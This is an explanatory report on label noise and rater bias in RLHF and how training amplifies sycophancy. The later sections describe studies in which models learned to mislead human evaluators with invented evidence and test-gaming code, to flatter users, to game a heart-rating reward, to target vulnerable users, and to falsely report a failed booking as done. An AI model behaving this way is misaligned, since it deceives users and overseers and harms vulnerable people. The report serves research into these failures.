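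Wang and colleagues also trained new reward models on one-tenth of the data at a time. Models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs did worse than chance on the held-out labels, and those trained on the next 20% scored about 50%. The first result is partly circular, because the researchers had selected those pairs for having labels that contradicted the pattern in the rest of the data. A model that learns from them will contradict the rest of the data too. The second result makes Wu's experiment even harder to explain, because if a model learns almost nothing from close pairs, reversing them shouldn't destroy what it learns from the others.

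Instead of deleting doubtful pairs, the researchers can replace each label with a probability. The target t for the chosen answer is the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward margin equal to the preference strength. If a new reward model predicts probability p for the chosen answer, its loss is

loss = −[t × ln p + (1 − t) × ln(1 − p)]

The loss is smallest when p equals t. For the question about studying, t is 0.3%, so the new model learns to score the answer that the rater rejected much higher than the one the rater chose. A pair with a strength near zero gets a target near 50%, so the new model learns to score its two answers about equally.

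The new model therefore learns to imitate the average of the ten old ones. Averaging removes some of the random errors in individual labels, but the ten models learned from the same raters, so any bias in the labels will appear in all of them.

### Dropping the examples that fit worst

Pan and colleagues combine filtering and training in a single method based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. They work with labels for single answers, such as "helpful" or "not helpful". The method compares every labelled answer with the reward model's prediction for every other answer:

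cost = distance between the two texts + mismatch between the label and the prediction

The distance comes from numerical representations of the texts, so similar answers are close together. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label to a prediction, including labels that fit nothing nearby. The new method matches only a fixed share of the labels and drops the ones that are hardest to match. The reward model trains on the rest, its predictions change, and the matching starts again.

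To test the method, the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and measured errors on labels they had not changed. On NVIDIA's original HelpSteer data, the method reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063. The best of 15 rival methods reached 0.066. A simpler version that dropped labels without comparing the texts reached 0.065, so dropping labels accounted for most of the improvement.

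The flips in this test were random, which is the easy case. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels fit their surroundings better than wrong ones, and that it may fail when errors imitate a systematic pattern. Raters who consistently favor confident mistakes would produce such a pattern.

### Why disagreement with a model doesn't prove an error

The method requires an estimate of how many labels to drop. Pan and colleagues got this from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, but 39% in Anthropic's data and 48% in a dataset based on Reddit votes.

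The 39% is not an error rate for preference labels. Cleanlab checked 321,600 items, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's training data, so the researchers apparently treated each answer as a separate item, good if it had won and bad if it had lost. But a comparison only shows which answer was better. When two excellent answers compete, one has to lose, and a model given only the loser will reasonably predict that it is good. In the harmlessness data, nonsense often beat abuse and so counts as good. Cleanlab can flag both cases even when no rater made a mistake. This probably also explains why the two datasets built from comparisons have far higher figures than the ones built from ratings.

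The 25% found by Wang and colleagues comes from pairs, so it avoids this problem, but one would expect about the same from any reward model. A model that predicts 72.6% of held-out labels contradicts the other 27.4%. The contradicted labels include misclicks, minority opinions, and cases where the rater was right and the model was wrong.

The table shows how each repair would affect the share of raters who choose the technical answer to the sky question, starting from an assumed 70%.

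| Repair | Share for the technical answer |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Majority vote of three raters | 78% |
| Corrected loss, assuming that 20% of labels flipped | 83% |
| Target probabilities from models that learned the split exactly | 70% |
| Removing labels that a reward model contradicts | 100% |

The repairs cannot distinguish between the possible reasons why the other 30% of annotators disagreed with the majority. Raising the majority's share improves the labels if those annotators misclicked, but it erases their preference if they wanted a plainer explanation. If they noticed the wrong exponent, removing their labels lowers label accuracy from 30% to zero.

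Pooling, weighting, corrected losses and filtering by a model's scores therefore correct only random error. Fixing a bias requires information from outside the labels. For example, when Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 labels that penalized refusals, they had already decided that the reward model should prefer safe answers. A penalty on agreeing with the user changes the reward instead of the labels, but someone still has to identify the bias first.

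### The case for keeping some disagreement

Keeping only pairs on which everyone agrees can make the training data less useful, even when the minority labels are mistakes. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) used the early summarization data, where some pairs had labels from many raters. On one pair, 22 raters chose the same summary, and on another, raters split 11 to 11. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one selected at random.

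The reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on pairs with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that pairs with high agreement tend to differ obviously in quality, so a model trained only on them learns superficial features. Wang and colleagues found something similar in Anthropic's data: the 10% of pairs with the highest preference strength were not the best training set on their own.

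The advantage depends on what the model is supposed to learn. The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. These are the rank correlations for the best version of each model:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
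| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The mixed set was best for coherence and relevance, but much worse than the high-agreement set for factual consistency, which measures whether a summary matches its source. Filtering for agreement might therefore be sensible if factual accuracy is the main concern. However, the random set did well on everything. The random and spread sets had similar mixes of agreement levels but very different results, which suggests that some of the results depend on which 2,000 pairs each set happened to contain. The study also covers only summaries.

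So there is a reasonable case for removing pairs that split raters evenly, but a weak one for keeping only the unanimous pairs.

### Whether AI raters escape the problem

AI raters don't get tired, and they can give nearly the same answer every time. Wu tested whether they also keep track of their own choices better than people do. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and explained their choices. A follow-up message then calmly congratulated the model on preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate.

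Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Human participants had missed 91% of swaps, but the comparison is unfair to them because they could see only one answer, while the models still had both answers and their own earlier explanation in the conversation.

When Wu asked the models for a choice without an explanation in the first step, four of them accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The four models had apparently been relying on the text of their earlier explanations. Six other models still corrected the statement almost every time.

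Wu also tried mild pressure. The message correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but added that the other one was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median model switched answers 91.4% of the time. A coding error spoiled the test for the other two models. Switching can be reasonable when two answers are similar, but the message offered no argument for it.

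Wu reports that models accepted false statements more often when their original preference was weak. Wu calls a preference weak if the model chose the answer that the human rater rejected. Such disagreement may be more common on close pairs, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model preferred its choice.

Neither weakness should affect routine labelling much, because an AI rater normally reads two answers, chooses one, and receives no further input. Pressure might matter if an answer included arguments for giving it a high score. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and several were small, so newer ones may behave differently.

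The more serious problem with AI raters is their consistent errors. Asking the same model again will usually produce the same mistake, and pooling several models helps only if their mistakes differ. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges favored flattering answers far more often than people did. Replacing human raters with these judges would reduce the random error but add a bias that the people didn't have.

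Automated labelling can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to judgment. Wu cites a software bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with ratings by GPT-4. Correcting the ratings changed which answer was preferred in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only months after the dataset's release, when they looked through the examples by hand.

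## What happens when a policy is trained on these rewards

A small bias in the labels can become a large one in the policy, because training can favor the higher-scoring answer far more strongly than the raters did. The theory is simple, but the evidence from real training is less straightforward. The best-known experiment on misled raters has serious faults, and the clearest case in a commercial product involved users' thumbs-up ratings as well as ordinary training rewards.

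### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident mistake to a correct answer. A reward model that learns this split exactly gives the mistake a margin of ln(0.6/0.4), which is ln 1.5 or about 0.41. Ideal training multiplies the odds by e^(β × margin), where the optimization strength β is 1 divided by the weight of the drift penalty, so

odds of the mistake after training = odds before training × 1.5^β

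If a policy starts out making the mistake half the time, training at a strength of 1 raises that to 60%, the same rate at which raters prefer the mistake. At a strength of 10, the policy makes the mistake about 98% of the time (odds of about 58 to 1).

| Raters who prefer the answer | Policy at strength 1 | At strength 5 | At strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
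| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

The high strengths are realistic. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that engineers typically set the penalty weight between 0.01 and 0.1, which means strengths of 10 to 100. But the formula assumes that training reaches the best possible policy, and real runs may stop short of it because computing power is limited.

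Best-of-N sampling can amplify even a tiny margin of preference among raters. Even if only 51% of raters preferred a mistake, the reward model will pick a response that contains it whenever one is drawn. If the policy makes the mistake half the time, it will appear at least once in 94% of sets of four draws and 99.6% of sets of eight.

The policy's existing knowledge offers some protection. If it initially makes the mistake 1% of the time, training at a strength of 5 raises that to only 7%, but a strength of 10 raises it to 37%. The policy's initial preference can also override that of most raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that a language model often assigns one of two answers a much higher probability, especially when their lengths differ. If a policy initially gives one answer 99% of the time and 60% of raters prefer the other,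 training at a strength of 1 only lowers that to 98.5%.

Whether amplifying the majority's preference helps depends on why the raters disagreed, as with a majority vote. If the minority misclicked, amplification removes their errors, which Slocum and colleagues give as one reason some amplification can be useful. But it also suppresses differences in taste and entrenches any mistake the majority made.

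Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so that engineers can reward variety separately from staying close to the starting policy. With the right setting and a starting policy that favors neither answer, the trained policy would match the raters' 60-40 split. That would suit a difference in taste, but if the majority were mistaken, the policy would still give the wrong answer 60% of the time. In practice, they got the best results from a compromise, because answer quality fell when they pushed variety too far.

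### When training increases agreement with false beliefs

Real prompts have many possible answers, some of which agree with the user and some of which don't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training will increase the share that endorses a false belief. Each answer gets a weight of e^(β × score), and the trained policy gives an answer in proportion to its starting probability times this weight. The change in agreement is then

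change = p × (1 − p) × (A − C) / W

Here p is the share of answers that agreed before training, and A, C and W are the average weights of the agreeing answers, the correcting answers and all answers, respectively. In the two-answer example at a strength of 1, p is 0.5, A is 1.5, C is 1 and W is 1.25, so the share of agreeing answers rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%.

The paper also states this condition as a covariance. Agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have higher weights on average than correcting ones. When optimization is weak, comparing the average scores of the two groups is enough to predict whether agreement will rise or fall, but when it is strong, a few very high scores can outweigh the rest.

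Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 3. A policy that starts at 50/50 will agree 70% of the time at an optimization strength of 1, but only 20% of the time at a strength of 3, because by then it mostly produces the few corrections that score 3. A few very persuasive falsehoods could have the opposite effect.

To trace the scores back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues consider only pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one. The bias for a prompt is the average over these pairs of

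ln(share who prefer the agreeing answer / share who prefer the correction)

If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this number equals the difference between the average scores of the two kinds of answer. It can be negative even if agreement usually wins. Suppose 60% of raters prefer agreement to nine out of ten corrections, but only 2% prefer it to the tenth, which is unusually clear. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, but the average log-odds are slightly below zero, so weak optimization would make the policy agree slightly less. (If the choices don't fit the model, a small bias may fail to predict the direction of the scores.)

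Raters may reward responses that agree with the user, whether the user believes a claim or rejects it, so balancing a dataset between the two sides of a debate wouldn't remove this bias.

The researchers tested how common such rewards are using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" In one, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and guessed that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score.

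On most prompts, the reward favored the correction. The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain, because the two sets of instructions may have changed the tone and length of the answers as well as their content. At least one question, about the model's favorite color, had no factual answer. In one of the published prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts counted towards the result, some of the agreement was with true beliefs. The reward models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, though the largest did no better than the smallest.

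Shapira and colleagues then used best-of-N to test whether these scores predicted behavior. As N increased, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and less often on the other prompts. Some of this is expected, since best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer. But the researchers had measured the scores on answers that a different model wrote under special instructions, so the result shows that the pattern also holds for ordinary answers. The same policy also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before, though this compares only one pair of models.

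Other results are mixed, as expected if the direction varies from prompt to prompt. Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) examined feedback on poems that the user said they liked or disliked, and found that training against one public reward model had at most a slight effect.

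#### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

penalty = (1/β) × ln(A/C), or zero if that is negative

Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting one, the policy trained with this penalty is provably the closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. In the two-answer example, the penalty is ln 1.5 at any strength. This cancels the whole margin and leaves the policy at 50/50, so it still makes the mistake half the time. The penalty prevents training from making sycophancy worse but doesn't remove the sycophancy the starting policy already had.

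The researchers did not test the penalty. It requires a detector that recognizes stated and implied agreement, and a way to know that the user's belief is false. A strongly optimized policy may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* provides some evidence that the general approach works. It used a simple classifier to detect sycophancy, and optimizing for the penalized reward reduced sycophancy more than optimizing for the original reward did.

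#### Raters who write their own prompts

Raters may favor answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that collecting labels from people who didn't write the prompts would produce less sycophantic models. The AI researcher John Schulman had earlier suggested something similar, in a comment that Lambert (2025) quotes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*.

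None of these sources tested this. It matters because both Anthropic's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's visitors judged answers to their own messages. But using strangers as raters would solve only part of the problem, since the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' misconception experiment judged replies to someone else and still sometimes preferred the convincing falsehood. A simple, direct test would be to have the prompt writers and a group of strangers label the same pairs.

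### Whether training teaches models to mislead raters

A policy can also raise its score by making its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happened in ordinary training, without anyone intending it. They used two tasks with known correct answers, so they could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

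In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers trained one policy on a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and another on a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments. In the programming task, the model wrote Python. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the students in a pilot study, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

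People then judged the answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that people approved |
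|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points in reading and 18 in programming. With the task-specific reward, the readers ended up judging answers less accurately than chance.

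Less effort doesn't explain this, because the raters spent at least as long on the trained models' answers. The arguments had become more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the student's tests but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

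As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. These policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

#### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and noticed that the trained policy almost always gave the same letter as its answer. They describe what they found in the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025):

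- The reward model in the reading task never received the passage. It saw only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.
- The policy received only the start of each passage, cut off after several hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.
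- In the programming task, about a third of the prompts were cut short. A limit of 384 tokens on the programs may also have encouraged dense code that is harder to read.

If a policy can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognize it, training can only make the policy more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues corrected the reading experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

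The original researchers replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that real raters often can't check a long text either, and that judges in earlier research had not seen the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and that the published paper never mentions the limits.

The criticism is strong on correctness. It shows that the reading experiment was not typical of RLHF, and that the same kind of reward can make a policy much more accurate if the information is available. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their policy still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody knows whether people would find those errors more convincing than the ones it made before training.

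They also ran a version with the new model and the passages again cut or missing. Accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the run didn't meet their definition of exploiting the reward. Wen and colleagues had claimed only that correctness barely improved, which arguably makes this result closer to theirs than the critics suggest.

The programming result has fewer known problems because most of the prompts were complete. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment. The result is weak evidence about preference labels, though, because the reward came from automatic tests.

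The experiment by Wen and colleagues is therefore best read as an extreme case, in which the reward contains information about persuasiveness and almost none about truth. Real preference labels fall between that extreme and labels based on a perfect check of each answer. The risk is greatest on tasks where raters have too little time or knowledge to check an answer.

### The GPT-4o update and users' ratings

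On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2 it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked helpful separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably strengthened the shift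 toward sycophancy.

A modest change of weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, and the reward from users' ratings scores it 1 higher. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer leads by 0.2. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. With an optimization strength of 10, a policy that started at 50/50 would flatter 12% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, and because it changed several things at once, its account can't show how much the ratings contributed.)

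#### How a thumbs-up differs from a paid comparison

When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, anything that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic or the user's mood, is the same for both answers and cancels out of the reward margin. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, so nothing cancels, and a reward model can predict it from the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots already in use, found that the balance of positive and negative ratings differed greatly between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation, and that reward models used this difference as a shortcut. The models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

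Users also choose when to rate. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, they often leave a useful clarifying question unrated and reward the final answer, or give a thumbs-up while saying goodbye, when flattery is common. Paid raters label whatever they receive and usually have instructions, whereas users have no instructions and always judge replies to their own messages, which Shapira and colleagues suspect causes more sycophancy.

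Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured the effect of training on such ratings in Meta's chatbot. Users could mark a message with a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety from paid raters. They then tested three policies, each on at least a million live prompts:

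| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tended to leave hearts at the end of friendly conversations. The most strongly trained policy used the word four times as often as the baseline and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Han and colleagues had made sure that the reward model hardly favored longer answers, and length barely changed, but the policy still exploited the link between "bye" and hearts.

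Hearts were a meaningful signal, since new users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Hearts did rise by 28%, though that is only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. But training on a reward model that accurately predicts users' reactions can still make the answers less helpful.

An average over all users can also hide serious harm to a few. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. Some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior, such as drug use. Even when they made up only 2% of the total, the policy learned to identify them from their background details and encourage that behavior, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

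This fits the theory, because training changes the policy's answers separately for each kind of prompt. The answers to each kind depend on how the raters of those prompts behave, even if they are a tiny share of all raters. The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such answers. In another test, the policy learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. The simulated users rated the reply before they would have discovered the error.

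#### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before the full release and judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A test like that can't expose a bias in the ratings, because a policy that has learned to get better ratings will look better. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' positive response.

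OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and would let concerns about a model's behavior block a release, even if the users who tried the model liked it.
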